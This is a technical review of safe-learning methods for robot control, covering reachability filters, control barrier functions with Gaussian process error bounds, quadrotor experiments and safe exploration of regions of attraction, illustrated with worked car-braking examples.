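Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), built a filter that learns its error bound and then keeps checking it. Fisac and colleagues, an overlapping team, generalised the method. Both groups tested their methods on quadrotors that controlled their own altitude indoors.

The method starts from a rough model of the physics, called the nominal model. In the 2017 version, the state is the quadrotor's altitude and vertical velocity. Its acceleration is the thrust minus gravity, plus an unknown term d(x) for everything the model leaves out. The researchers found the thrust constants by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale and recording how much the reading dropped.

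In flight, the software subtracts the nominal model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration. Each difference, or residual, is a noisy measurement of d at the current altitude and velocity. A Gaussian process fitted to the residuals gives a mean and standard deviation at every point on a grid of states. The bound D(x) extends about two standard deviations on either side of the mean.

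A solver then computes V and the fallback policy on the same grid and stores both in a table. The filter looks up V many times a second and switches to the fallback action whenever V is not positive. After each new batch of data, the software refits the kernel's parameters and recomputes the bound and then V.

The Gaussian process learns only a small correction to a nominal model that already includes gravity and thrust, and where it has no data, its prediction returns to that model. But a band of two standard deviations is not a uniform bound, and this one also depends on kernel parameters fitted to the same data. The method therefore needs a way to detect when the bound is wrong.

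### Checking the bound in flight

Akametalu and colleagues compare each new residual with the bound. Their reliability margin is 1 when the residual is in the middle of the bound, 0 at its edge and negative outside it. If the bound runs from −2 to 2 m/s², a residual of 1.9 gives a margin of 0.05. In their flights, when the margin was 0.1 or less, the filter raised its threshold from zero to the current value of V, so it treated the quadrotor as being on the new edge of the safe set.

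The proof uses the result about levels. The quadrotor stays safe if the bound contains the true error everywhere along at least one level of V between zero and the new threshold, even if nobody knows which level that is. The filter starts the fallback policy while V is still above that level, and the policy then keeps V from falling below it.

Fisac and colleagues replace the margin with a probability. They update the Gaussian process with the newest residuals and compute the probability that the true error lies inside the old bound. Suppose the old bound came from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², so it ran from −1.96 to 1.96 m/s² and contained 95% of the probability. If new residuals move the mean to 1.5, only 68% remains inside. When the probability drops below a chosen threshold, the fallback policy takes over, and the task policy resumes control once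 the probability recovers. This check catches some errors that σ alone misses, because surprising measurements shift the mean.

This check is local because it covers only the quadrotor's current state. Fisac and colleagues also define a global check, which is the probability that the bound holds everywhere on some level set of V between zero and the current value. That would give a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever, but it requires the joint probability of many Gaussian variables, and the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 at a time. They used the local check in their flights and call it a "useful heuristic effort" where the conditions of the global theorem don't hold.

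### The quadrotor flights

In their first flight test, Akametalu and colleagues gave a quadrotor a 60-second path that deliberately led outside its permitted altitudes of 0.5 to 2.8 m. On the first run, the filter used a safe set computed from a wide error bound chosen in advance, and it kept the quadrotor within the limits. They then fitted a Gaussian process to the flight data and computed a second safe set, which was too large because the new bound did not contain the true error in some regions. Five seconds into the second run, a residual came close to the edge of the bound and the filter raised its threshold. It did this several times, and the quadrotor finished the run safely. A third safe set, computed afterwards, was larger than the first and smaller than the second.

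They then compared filters with and without the check, starting from a bound one-tenth as wide as the original. The quadrotor hit the ground twice without the check. With the check, the filter kept raising its threshold until the quadrotor had retreated to the state with the highest V on the grid, where it waited for a better bound. The theorem did not apply, because the residuals were outside the bound from the beginning, but the retreat still worked.

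Fisac and colleagues first tested a learning algorithm as the task policy, with all its weights starting at zero, so it initially let the quadrotor fall. The filter used a fixed error bound of ±1.5 m/s², which it neither learned nor checked. As the quadrotor neared the floor, the filter commanded full thrust, and it kept intervening for most of the next 40 seconds. By about 60 seconds, the policy could roughly follow a path that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor, and the quadrotor never crashed.

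The filter's interventions slowed the learning, because the algorithm learns from the effects of its own commands and the filter kept replacing them. Akametalu and colleagues had already tried adding a penalty to the learning algorithm's objective that grows without limit as V approaches the filter's threshold. They tested it in simulation on a cart that must swing a pendulum upright without leaving a 1 m track. Over 100 seconds, the version with the penalty learned the task sooner and the filter intervened less.

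In Fisac and colleagues' second experiment, the same pattern occurred during a single flight. After 10 seconds of data, the software computed a new bound and safe set in about 2 seconds, but both were too optimistic, and the check repeatedly stopped the quadrotor from descending. A bound based on 20 seconds of data gave a safe set of intermediate size, and the check did not intervene again.

In the last experiment, a fan on the floor blew at a lighter quadrotor from about 45 seconds into the flight. The bound of ±2 m/s² was ample in still air, but data collected before the fan started could not have included its effect. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly without the check. When the check was on, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

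These flights are good evidence for the online check but weaker evidence for the learned bounds, since the first learned bound was too narrow in both papers. The comparisons also rest on single flights, so they don't give a failure rate. The fan was a fairly easy test because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the residuals gave some warning before the situation became dangerous. The theory assumes such gradual change, and a disturbance that changed abruptly with position could push the quadrotor into the floor before the check detected it.

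### Bounding the Hamiltonian directly

The quadrotor method needs a nominal model and assumes that the unknown term depends on the state but not on the action. Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025) avoid both requirements in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*. The dynamics enter the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality only through H, so a lower bound on H is enough to give a lower bound on V. They build the bound on H directly from recorded states, actions and rates of change.

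Like the LoSBO algorithm, their method needs a limit L on how quickly the dynamics can vary from one state to another. Each recorded rate of change then gives its own guarantee at state x, and the calculation can use the best one. If one test guarantees that the car brakes at 2.8 m/s² or more at 6 m/s, and another guarantees 3.2, the calculation uses 3.2. In general, with recorded rates of change vᵢ at states xᵢ, the data-driven Hamiltonian is

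Ĥ(x, p) = max over i of [ p · vᵢ − L ‖x − xᵢ‖ ‖p‖ ]

The subtracted term is the worst possible change between the recorded state and x. Ĥ can't exceed the true H, because the controller can repeat any recorded action and may have better ones.

Choi and colleagues prove that the resulting V is also too low by constructing an imaginary game. One player picks a recorded rate of change, and an opponent then alters it by up to the amount L permits. The value of this game solves the inequality with Ĥ in place of H. The real system corresponds to an opponent who doesn't always choose the worst alteration, so the real V is at least as high as the game's value, and the computed safe set lies inside the true one.

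The guarantee covers only the time horizon of the calculation. Choi and colleagues suggest two ways to extend it to all time. Engineers can lengthen the horizon until V converges, which needs some extra mathematical care, or they can require the system to reach a set where a controller can already keep it indefinitely.

The weak point is again L. Besides being hard to estimate, it is one number for the whole state space, so the steepest region determines the uncertainty everywhere. Oh and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian process over the whole dynamics, as a function of both state and action. With μ as its mean and Σ as its table of variances and covariances, their lower bound is

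Ĥ(x, p) = max over u of [ p · μ(x, u) − β √(pᵀ Σ(x, u) p) ]

For each action, this subtracts β standard deviations from the predicted rate of change of V. For the car after its two noisy braking tests, a β of 5 would lower the predicted braking at 8 m/s from 3.23 to about 2.3 m/s². The uncertainty is now small near the data and large elsewhere. The maximum is also taken over every action available to the controller, while the Lipschitz version uses only actions in the data.

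### Two ways to choose beta

Let M be the largest prediction error, in standard deviations, over all states, actions and directions. If M is at most β, then Ĥ is at most H everywhere, so the computed V is at most the true V and the computed set lies inside the true safe set. M is unknown because the true dynamics are unknown, but the Gaussian process gives a probability distribution for M, and β must be large enough that M exceeds β with probability at most Δ.

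One choice is a formula:

β = E[M] + √(2 ln(1/Δ))

This version holds over the continuous range of states and actions. It relies on the Borell-TIS inequality, which limits how far the maximum of a Gaussian random function is likely to rise above its expected value, E[M]. In Oh and colleagues' test, E[M] was about 4.3, so for Δ = 0.1 the formula gives 4.3 + 2.15 = 6.45.

The other way to choose β is to simulate. The software draws 1,000 possible dynamics from the Gaussian process, calculates M for each on the solver's grid, and takes the 901st smallest, which gives β = 4.73. This relies on the ranking argument from split conformal prediction, with simulated functions in place of held-out data. The formula is more cautious because it allows for a standard deviation of 1 in M, while the standard deviation in this test was 0.32.

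The test system had two state variables and one action, and the researchers drew its dynamics at random from the Gaussian process that the method assumed. The failure set contained every state whose first variable was above 1 or below −1, and the horizon was one unit of time. The method received 100 observations, and the table shows how much of the true safe set it recovered.

| Allowed failure probability Δ | β from the formula | Safe set recovered | β from simulation | Safe set recovered |
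|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.48 | 69.8% | 4.26 | 78.8% |
| 10% | 6.45 | 63.0% | 4.73 | 74.6% |
| 1% | 7.33 | 54.5% | 5.32 | 70.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.02 | 48.7% | 5.63 | 68.3% |

Here Δ limits the probability that the computed set contains a state outside the true safe set, which is different from the probability of a crash on any one run. Lowering Δ from 10% to 0.1% with the simulated β loses only about six percentage points of the safe set, so there is little reason to accept a high Δ.

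The multipliers are much larger than the 2 that the quadrotor experiments used. Since M averaged about 4.3, a band of two standard deviations would almost never have contained the whole function in this test. The resulting safe set could still have been correct. With Δ = 50%, the true M was 4.41 and β only 4.26, so the bound failed somewhere, yet the computed set contained no unsafe state. An error outside the bound is harmless if it occurs where it doesn't affect V, or if it makes the system safer.

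### Comparison with the Lipschitz method

On the same data, the Lipschitz method recovered 51.3% of the true safe set, using a value of L that Oh and colleagues calculated from the true dynamics, which would be unknown in practice. The Gaussian process version with the simulated β still recovered more at every Δ. With the formula's β, it recovered slightly less than the Lipschitz method at Δ = 0.1%.

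The comparison helped the Gaussian process too, because its assumptions were exactly true. A correct L gives a deterministic guarantee for every system that satisfies it. The Gaussian process gives a larger set, but its guarantee has a small chance of error and requires a stronger assumption. These results cover only one system, which the researchers chose from three random draws because its safe sets were visually clear.

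In a second test, the assumptions did not hold. The dynamics were random quadratic polynomials in the actions, combined with linear terms in the two state variables, and the method received 50 observations. The system had to reach a small disc around the origin within half a unit of time without leaving a square. With Δ = 10% and the simulated β, a squared exponential kernel recovered 92.4% of the true safe set, or 91.9% with a linear term added. A rougher kernel, the Matérn-5/2, recovered 57.0%. The Lipschitz method recovered 11.4%, again with L calculated from the true dynamics.

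So a Gaussian process can do well on dynamics it wouldn't have generated. But the benchmark uses polynomials, which are very smooth, so it doesn't test the dangerous mistake of choosing a kernel smoother than the true dynamics. A system with abrupt changes, such as a wheel that suddenly loses its grip, would be a more demanding test.

### Noise, fixed kernels and grids

The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that every observation is exact and that the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so it doesn't allow for sensor noise or gusts of wind. Real software usually estimates rates of change from successive position measurements, which amplifies sensor noise. The quadrotor filters include a noise term for this reason. Oh and colleagues mention a 2026 extension of the Lipschitz method to noisy measurements and bounded disturbances.

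The theorem also assumes that the kernel and its parameters are known. In the polynomial test, the researchers fitted them to the same 50 observations, and Δ doesn't include the chance of a poor fit. The method also lacks an online check like the one that protected the quadrotors. Adding one seems worthwhile, because the result about levels holds for any V derived from a valid inequality of this kind, and a poor kernel would often show up in the residuals.

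Solving on a grid adds further error. The guarantee for the simulated β compares two numerical solutions on the same grid, one using Ĥ and the other using the true H, but doesn't compare either with the true safe set in continuous space. The percentages in the table have the same limitation, since the "true" safe set was itself a numerical solution. Its grid points were 0.2 apart and the kernel's length-scale was 0.3, so the correlation between neighbouring points was about 0.80, and the dynamics could still vary somewhat between them. At most 189 of the grid points that Oh and colleagues reported on lay outside the failure set.

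The formula's β is meant to cover the gaps between grid points, but the researchers estimated E[M] from values on the grid, which can only make the estimate too low. In the polynomial test, the grid had 100 million state-action pairs, and they calibrated β on 10,000 of them, although the theorem for the simulated β requires all of them. The true dynamics stayed within the bound at those 10,000 pairs and, because the system is so smooth, probably did elsewhere too, but the stated 90% guarantee doesn't formally apply.

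The solver adds its own approximations. Oh and colleagues used a standard scheme that smooths V to keep the calculation stable, which also blurs the edge of the safe set. Interpolating V between grid points introduces further error. For the car with exact brakes, straight-line interpolation between speeds 1 m/s apart gives a V that is up to 3 cm too low, which makes the filter more cautious. Where V curves the other way, interpolation makes it too high, and a filter could pass an action it should have blocked. A finer grid reduces all these errors, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

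## How do control barrier functions filter actions under model uncertainty?

For a filter based on a control barrier function, the engineer supplies a formula for h(x), and at each moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem for the current state alone. Because the method doesn't need a grid, it can control machines with more state variables than grid-based reachability can handle. The filter protects only the set where h is zero or more.

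### The barrier condition

For the car, let D be the distance to the wall (in this section, D is not the error set), v the speed, a the braking limit and e the error bound. One valid barrier function is

h = D − v²/(2(a − e))

This is the distance left after stopping with the weakest braking the bound allows. Here it equals V, although a barrier function doesn't have to.

An action is admissible if it satisfies the barrier condition

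ḣ(x, u) + κ h(x) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under action u. The barrier gain κ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. With a gain of 1 per second, h may fall by at most 4 m each second where it equals 4 m, and by at most 1 m each second where it equals 1 m. Where h is zero it may not fall at all, so the car can't leave the set.

Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall at 8 m/s, with a = 4 m/s² and e = 2 m/s². Then h is 20 − 16 = 4 m. Without braking, h would fall at 8 m/s, and each 1 m/s² of actual deceleration reduces that rate by 4 m/s. The barrier condition allows h to fall at no more than 4 m/s, so the car must decelerate by at least 1 m/s². Since the brakes may fall short of the command by 2 m/s², the filter requires a braking command of at least 3 m/s².

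If the model were exact, h would be 20 − 8 = 12 m. The car could lose up to 12 m each second, and coasting loses only 8 m, so the filter would require no braking. The error bound both lowers h and reduces the guaranteed braking.

The gain κ determines how early the filter intervenes. With κ = 1 and a speed of 8 m/s, it starts to brake 32 m from the wall, twice the worst-case stopping distance. The braking builds up gradually, so this filter avoids the chatter of a switching filter. With κ = 2, it starts to brake at 24 m, and at 20 m it requires 2 m/s² of braking instead of the 3 m/s² required with κ = 1.

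### Changing the action as little as possible

The filter chooses the admissible action closest to the one that the task policy proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) + κ h(x) ≥ 0

*Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly more general version, with weights that penalize some changes more than others. The car has only one action, so if the task policy already brakes at 3 m/s² or more, the filter passes the command, and otherwise it raises the command to 3 m/s². With several actions, such as steering and braking, the filter finds the admissible combination nearest to the task policy's command.

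Nearly all of this work assumes control-affine dynamics, where the state changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u. The drift f(x) is the rate of change without any action, and the input gain g(x) is the effect of each unit of action on that rate. This makes ḣ a linear function of u, so the problem is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and a linear constraint. Computers can solve a small quadratic program at every control step.

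### Uncertainty that depends on the action

The car's filter begins braking as early as 32 m partly because it allows for an error of 2 m/s² even when the brakes are off. A more realistic assumption is that the error grows with the command. If the brakes deliver at least half of the commanded deceleration, a command of 2 m/s² is enough at 20 m.

A Gaussian process can learn how the error depends on the action. Let m(x, u) be the predicted rate of change of h and σ(x, u) its standard deviation. The barrier condition becomes

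m(x, u) − β σ(x, u) + κ h(x) ≥ 0

If only the drift is uncertain, σ is the same for every action, so the filter subtracts a fixed number and still solves a quadratic program. If the input gain is uncertain, σ grows with the size of the action. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues address this in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021). They use a kernel with one part for the drift and one for each component of the action, which makes the mean m linear in the action u and the variance σ² quadratic in it.

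The constraint then requires the length of a vector to be no more than a linear function of u. Such constraints describe cones, so the problem is called a second-order cone program. It takes more computation than a quadratic program, but it is still convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a poor solution. In the simulation by Castañeda and colleagues, each step took 7.4 ms on average on a laptop.

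Suppose the car's real deceleration is the command u multiplied by the brakes' effectiveness, plus an offset. The offset has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², the effectiveness has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s, and the two errors are independent. The deceleration then has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + s²u²). With h as before and β = 2 to keep the arithmetic simple, the lower end of the predicted deceleration must still be at least 1 m/s² at 20 m.

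| s | Command the filter needs at 20 m and 8 m/s | Deceleration guaranteed at the 4 m/s² limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |
| 0.3 | 2.8 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 0.4 | 5.2 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |
| 0.5 | no command is enough | none |

### When no action is admissible

In the last row, a stronger command doesn't help. Each extra 1 m/s² of command adds 1 m/s² to the predicted deceleration, but it also adds as much as 1 m/s² to the two standard deviations that the filter subtracts.

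Castañeda and colleagues generalise this. A solution must exist if, in some direction of action, the predicted effect on h per unit of action exceeds β times its standard deviation. They test for such a direction by calculating the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the squared uncertainty with the squared effect. If this eigenvalue is negative, the direction exists and the corresponding eigenvector gives it. For the car, the test reduces to 2s < 1.

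The program can also have a solution when the test fails, provided that the drift alone nearly satisfies the barrier condition. With s = 0.5, a car 40 m from the wall has an admissible action because it doesn't need to brake yet. If it continues at 8 m/s, it has no admissible action once it is within about 24 m of the wall. The full theorem by Castañeda and colleagues covers these cases too, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution. They call this property pointwise feasibility because the conditions apply to one state at a time, so a filter that has an admissible action now may have none a second later.

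The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the action. With s = 0.4, the test is satisfied, but the filter needs a braking command of 5.2 m/s² and the brakes accept at most 4 m/s². With s = 0.3, the brakes can carry out the filter's command at 20 m. But if the car reaches 16 m at the same speed, h is zero and the car must slow down at 2 m/s², while full braking guarantees only 1.5 m/s².

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car following another car that drove at a constant 14 m/s. The task policy's target speed was 24 m/s, and the following car had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds' travel, so h was the gap minus 1.8 times its speed. The nominal model had half the true mass and half the true rolling resistance. A filter based on this model alone let the gap fall below the limit after about 7 seconds.

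They trained the Gaussian process on the data from that run, then repeated the drive with the new filter. A run stopped if the program had no solution, which always happened before the car broke the limit, and its data was added to the model for the next run. After seven runs and 189 data points, the car completed the drive safely and behaved much like one whose filter used the true dynamics.

The simulation is a useful demonstration of the feasibility theory but limited evidence of safety. It can be stopped and restarted when no action is admissible, which isn't possible with a car on a motorway. The first data also came from a run that broke the limit. The theory assumes that the car can brake as hard as necessary, which at 24 m/s on the edge of the permitted set means decelerating at about 5.6 m/s².

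Castañeda and colleagues' error bound uses the older formula from Srinivas and colleagues, which gives a multiplier above 900 for 189 measurements (with δ = 0.05 and an information gain of 5). A filter with that multiplier would allow few actions unless σ were tiny. Castañeda and colleagues report a 95% probability level for the simulation, but not the multiplier they used.

### Data in the safe direction

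A filter can run out of admissible actions even with plenty of data, if the data come from the wrong actions. Suppose a driver cruises towards the wall for a long time without braking. The measurements show how the car coasts, but not how it responds to the brakes. The standard deviation of the brakes' effectiveness therefore stays at its initial value, for example 0.5, and the problem appears only when the car has to brake.

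Harder braking would have reduced the model's uncertainty much more. With a measurement noise of 0.2 m/s² and the same uncertain offset, one measurement at a command of 4 m/s² cuts the standard deviation of the effectiveness from 0.5 to about 0.09. A measurement at 0.4 m/s² only cuts it to 0.44, because the noise and the offset hide most of the brakes' effect.

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (*Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, 2022) therefore run the eigenvalue test continuously, even when the car is far from danger. When the eigenvalue rises close to zero, the algorithm briefly overrides the task policy, acts in the direction of the eigenvector and adds the result to the data. The car, for example, brakes early to measure the effect of braking. Under several assumptions about h and the learned model, they prove that the filter then always has an admissible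 action and that the system stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof relies on making the test action as large as necessary. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, object that earlier guarantees of this kind may require actions larger than a real machine can produce, and that such algorithms could trigger infinitely many measurements in a finite time. Their version requires the ratio of the Gaussian process's mean to its standard deviation to stay above a threshold. They calculate a finite action size that yields an informative enough measurement, which an engineer can compare with what the machine can deliver, and they prove that there is a minimum time between triggers.

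### Learning one number or the whole model

Castañeda and colleagues use a Gaussian process to predict only the error in the nominal model's value of ḣ, rather than learning the full dynamics. They measure this error by dividing the change in h between two moments by the time between them, then subtracting the nominal model's value. Because the error is a single number, the learning problem stays small even when the machine has many state variables. But the error depends on h, so if the engineer redefines what counts as failure, the software has to fit the Gaussian process again, though it can reuse the recorded trajectories.

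Dhiman and colleagues learn the drift and the input gain directly, so the learned model works with any h. This requires learning n(1 + m) functions for n state variables and m actions, or 4 for the car and 60 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 4 actions. They use a matrix-variate Gaussian process, which models the correlations between these functions with about as much computation as learning each one separately. Almubarak, Gandhi and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Process Barrier States for Safe Trajectory Optimization and Control*, consider the number of functions the method's main weakness.

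Almubarak and colleagues' method does not require the control-affine assumption. They add a state variable that grows without limit as the machine approaches failure, so any controller that keeps this variable finite also avoids failure. In a simulated obstacle course, a vehicle using the true model went through the narrow gaps, while one using learned dynamics took a wider route.

### When the action takes effect late

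The car's h includes its speed, so braking changes ḣ immediately. If h were the distance alone, ḣ would be −v, which braking can't change instantly, so the barrier condition would contain no action for the filter to choose. Such an h has relative degree two, because the action first appears in its second derivative.

A high-order barrier function solves this by applying the condition in stages. The engineer defines ζ = ḣ + k₁h and requires ζ̇ + k₂ζ ≥ 0. For the plain distance, ζ is k₁D − v, and its rate of change includes the braking. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (Aali and Liu, 2024) brings Gaussian processes into this method. Model error can enter at every stage, and the paper shows that each stage must use a linear function, such as k₁h, for the error to separate into one term that the Gaussian process can learn. The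 filter is again a cone program, and the paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for it to have a solution.

Requiring linear functions can make the protected set smaller. If the brakes guarantee 2 m/s², keeping ζ at or above zero at speeds up to 8 m/s requires k₁ to be at most 0.25 per second. The car then has to stay at least 32 m from the wall at 8 m/s. Replacing k₁D with 2√D would reduce this distance to 16 m. This replacement is possible for the car because the link between distance and speed is exact and only the braking is uncertain. For a machine with errors at both stages, the error would no longer separate out.

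Dhiman and colleagues also cover systems in which the barrier function must be differentiated more than once before the control input appears. Because they learn the full dynamics, they can calculate the mean and variance of the safety condition directly, and they give formulas for systems that need up to two differentiations (relative degree two).

### Computing the barrier function

In *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2020), Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani compute h instead of requiring the engineer to supply it. They assume that the input gain is known and learn the drift. The engineer chooses a general form for h, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and a finite list of actions. A solver finds coefficients that satisfy the barrier conditions at a sample of states. It then searches for a state outside the sample where the conditions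 fail, adds that state to the sample and tries again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, h is valid for every model error within the bound. The procedure may also run forever, or prove that no h of the chosen form exists.

Because the actions come from a finite list, the result respects the machine's limits, which most of the other methods don't guarantee. However, Jagtap and colleagues use the largest standard deviation across all permitted states. In the earlier two-test brake model, that would mean using the 1.00 m/s² from 20 m/s at every speed, including 8 m/s, where the standard deviation was 0.19 m/s².

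Their barrier condition is also stricter. Because it has no κh term, h can never decrease, even far from danger. With the car's h, the car would have to brake at 2 m/s² at any distance from the wall. The method is therefore better suited to designing a controller that avoids failure than a filter that usually leaves the task policy's actions unchanged.

### Updating the model in real time

The number of operations needed to refit a Gaussian process from scratch grows with the cube of the number of data points, p. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2025) keeps p fixed and updates the previous solution instead, which takes on the order of p² operations. With 100 data points, that is roughly 100 times fewer operations.

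The software has to discard an old measurement each time it adds a new one. It keeps one group of points for accuracy near the current state and a second group for accuracy elsewhere. It moves the point with the least influence on the current prediction from the first group to the second. It then deletes the point in the second group that is most correlated with the rest of the data, because that point adds the least information.

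The error bound is σ times a multiplier that the software can compute:

√(B² + p − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y)

B is again the limit on the norm of the unknown function, y is the list of measurements and ρ limits the noise. With B = 2 and p = 100, the multiplier is at most 10.2, far below the values from the older formula. The bound remains valid after the software discards data because it depends only on the points still in use. Since Gutierrez and Hoagg assume that the input gain is known, their filter remains a quadratic program. They report that it kept a simulated pendulum and a wheeled robot within their limits.

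The noise assumption is questionable, though. Gutierrez and Hoagg describe the noise as normally distributed with standard deviation ρ but also require that its magnitude never exceed ρ, and a normally distributed error exceeds one standard deviation in magnitude about 32% of the time. The bound is therefore credible for a sensor with a hard limit on its error, but not for one with ordinary Gaussian noise. Like the earlier frequentist bounds, it depends on a reliable B.

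### A valid barrier function

A more basic problem is that h may not be valid for the real machine. Castañeda et al. and Aali and Liu both design h on the nominal model and assume that it is also a barrier function for the true system. This assumption is reasonable for a broad class of systems if the nominal model correctly represents which states the actions can influence and the actions have no limits.

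When actions are limited, a filter can approve an action even though the car can no longer stop in time. Suppose the engineers believed that the brakes deliver 4 m/s² and wrote h = D − v²/8, but later tests show that only 2 m/s² is certain. At a distance of 12 m and a speed of 8 m/s, h is 4 m, and a deceleration of 2 m/s² satisfies the barrier condition exactly. The filter therefore allows it, although the car needs 16 m to stop. More data wouldn't help because the learned model is correct here, so the engineers would have to change h.

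Lederer and colleagues need only a barrier function h that is valid for a simple linear model and a known minimum for the effect of the actions. This works if the actions can be as large as necessary, but a car with limited brakes still needs an h that accounts for their strength. Reachability analysis computes such an h from the model and its error bound.

Sometimes h itself comes from data, for instance when a robot maps obstacles with a noisy sensor. *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (Long, Dhiman and colleagues, 2022) allows for errors in both h and the dynamics, and shows that the filter is still a cone program. The combined error is no longer normally distributed, so the paper uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance. For 95% confidence, this inequality requires a margin of about 4.4 standard deviations,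 compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution.

### From one moment to a whole journey

Dhiman and colleagues require the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability at each moment, and Long and colleagues require this at each state. Neither requirement gives the probability that the whole journey is safe. If a filter checks the car ten times a second and the condition holds with 99% probability each time, the condition would fail about 360 times an hour on average. Most of these failures would be harmless, because h would fall a little too fast while the car was still far from the wall. But the 99% figure doesn't limit how many happen near the wall.

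Raising the probability required at each check doesn't fully solve the problem, because the car's true dynamics determine which states it reaches, and the car may keep returning to states where the model is too optimistic.

A uniform bound avoids this, and Castañeda and colleagues (2022) use one in their proof. If the bound is right, the barrier condition holds throughout the trajectory, so the whole trajectory is safe with probability 1 − δ. However, the proof covers only the period for which the system's equations have a unique solution, and it shows only that this period is longer than zero.

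Almubarak and colleagues start from a limit on the rate of change of their extra variable. At any one moment, the rate stays below this limit with a chosen probability. In their safety proof, they assume the rate stays below the limit at all times with that same probability, which doesn't follow without a uniform bound.

### Between one check and the next

The barrier condition assumes that the filter adjusts the action continuously, but a computer holds each command until its next check. In the original example, the filter commands 3 m/s² at 20 m, and the worst error leaves 1 m/s² of real deceleration. After a tenth of a second, h has fallen from 4 m to about 3.6 m, which is safe. But if the next check came after two seconds, the car would be 6 m from the wall and still moving at 6 m/s. It would need 9 m to stop with the weakest braking in the bound, so h would be −3 m, even though the command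 satisfied the barrier condition when it was issued.

For this car, checking at least once every 1/κ, or one second, is enough, because h falls more and more slowly under constant deceleration. On other machines, h can fall faster and faster between checks, so engineers have to add a margin. Lederer and colleagues tighten the barrier condition by an amount that depends on the time between checks, and trigger new measurements early for the same reason. Dhiman and colleagues instead calculate how long the current command will remain safe with the required probability, and the filter computes a new command before that time runs out.

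## How can a system learn its own dynamics without leaving the safe set?

More data can enlarge a safe set, but a system may collect data only inside its current safe set. Suppose the car makes its test runs 20 m from the wall. If the brakes might deliver as little as 2 m/s², the car is guaranteed to stop only from 8.9 m/s or less. If the engineers knew that the brakes always deliver 3.5 m/s², the limit would be 11.8 m/s. But to measure the braking at 11 m/s, they would have to drive at 11 m/s, which the current error bound rules out.

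The engineers can solve this problem by using safe tests to predict braking at slightly higher speeds. Suppose the car brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more in tests at speeds up to 8.9 m/s, and braking changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. At 10 m/s, the car then brakes at about 3.3 m/s² or more, so it can stop from that speed in about 15 m. The engineers can now test at 10 m/s, and the results may justify a slightly higher speed.

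A safety filter alone doesn't ensure that a system learns its dynamics, because it blocks dangerous actions without choosing informative ones. A driver who never exceeds 5 m/s stays safe but learns nothing about braking at 9 m/s. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) warns that filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration in reinforcement learning, where software improves a policy by trial and error. To enlarge the safe set, an algorithm has to decide which data to collect.

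### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

A Lyapunov function W(x) is zero at a chosen resting point and positive everywhere else. Many papers call it V, but this report uses V for the safety value function. For a mechanical system, W might be the total energy. If a policy π makes W fall at every step, the system settles towards the resting point, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

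W usually falls only in part of the state space, so engineers look for a level c such that

W(f(x, π(x))) < W(x) for every state x with 0 < W(x) ≤ c

A system that starts below this level can never cross it, because every step lowers W. The states below c therefore belong to the policy's region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy brings the system to the resting point. The condition has to hold at every state below c, because otherwise one step could take the system to a state from which W rises again.

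For example, let the resting point be the centre of a lane and let W be the car's distance x from the centre, in metres. A learned model predicts that the steering policy halves this distance at each step. The error bound on the next position is ±0.4x² m, so it is small near the centre, where the engineers have data. In the worst case, the next distance is 0.5x + 0.4x², which is less than x when x is below 1.25 m. From 1 m the car moves to 0.9 m at worst, but from 1.5 m it could drift to 1.65 m.

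Any level below 1.25 m is therefore safe, whichever model inside the error bound is true. If more data halved the error bound, W would fall at every distance up to 2.5 m. But if the edge of the lane is 2 m from the centre, the engineers must still keep c below 2 m, because W can fall at states in the failure set.

### The learning loop

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, used this idea to learn the region of attraction of a fixed policy. A year later, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the method so that the policy improves too. The 2017 algorithm starts with a rough physics model, a Gaussian process for the model's error, a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is safe in a small region around the resting point. It then repeats five steps:

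1. Improve the policy using the current model.
2. Find the largest level c for which W falls at every state below c, under every model in the error bound.
3. Find the combinations of state and action that start below c and are certain to end below c.
4. Choose the combination with the most uncertain outcome, drive the system to that state with the current policy, and try the action.
5. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

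In step 2, the algorithm tests whether

W(μ(x, u)) + L_W β σ(x, u) < W(x), with u = π(x)

where L_W is the steepest slope of W. The next state can differ from the prediction by up to βσ, so W can be higher than predicted by up to L_W βσ.

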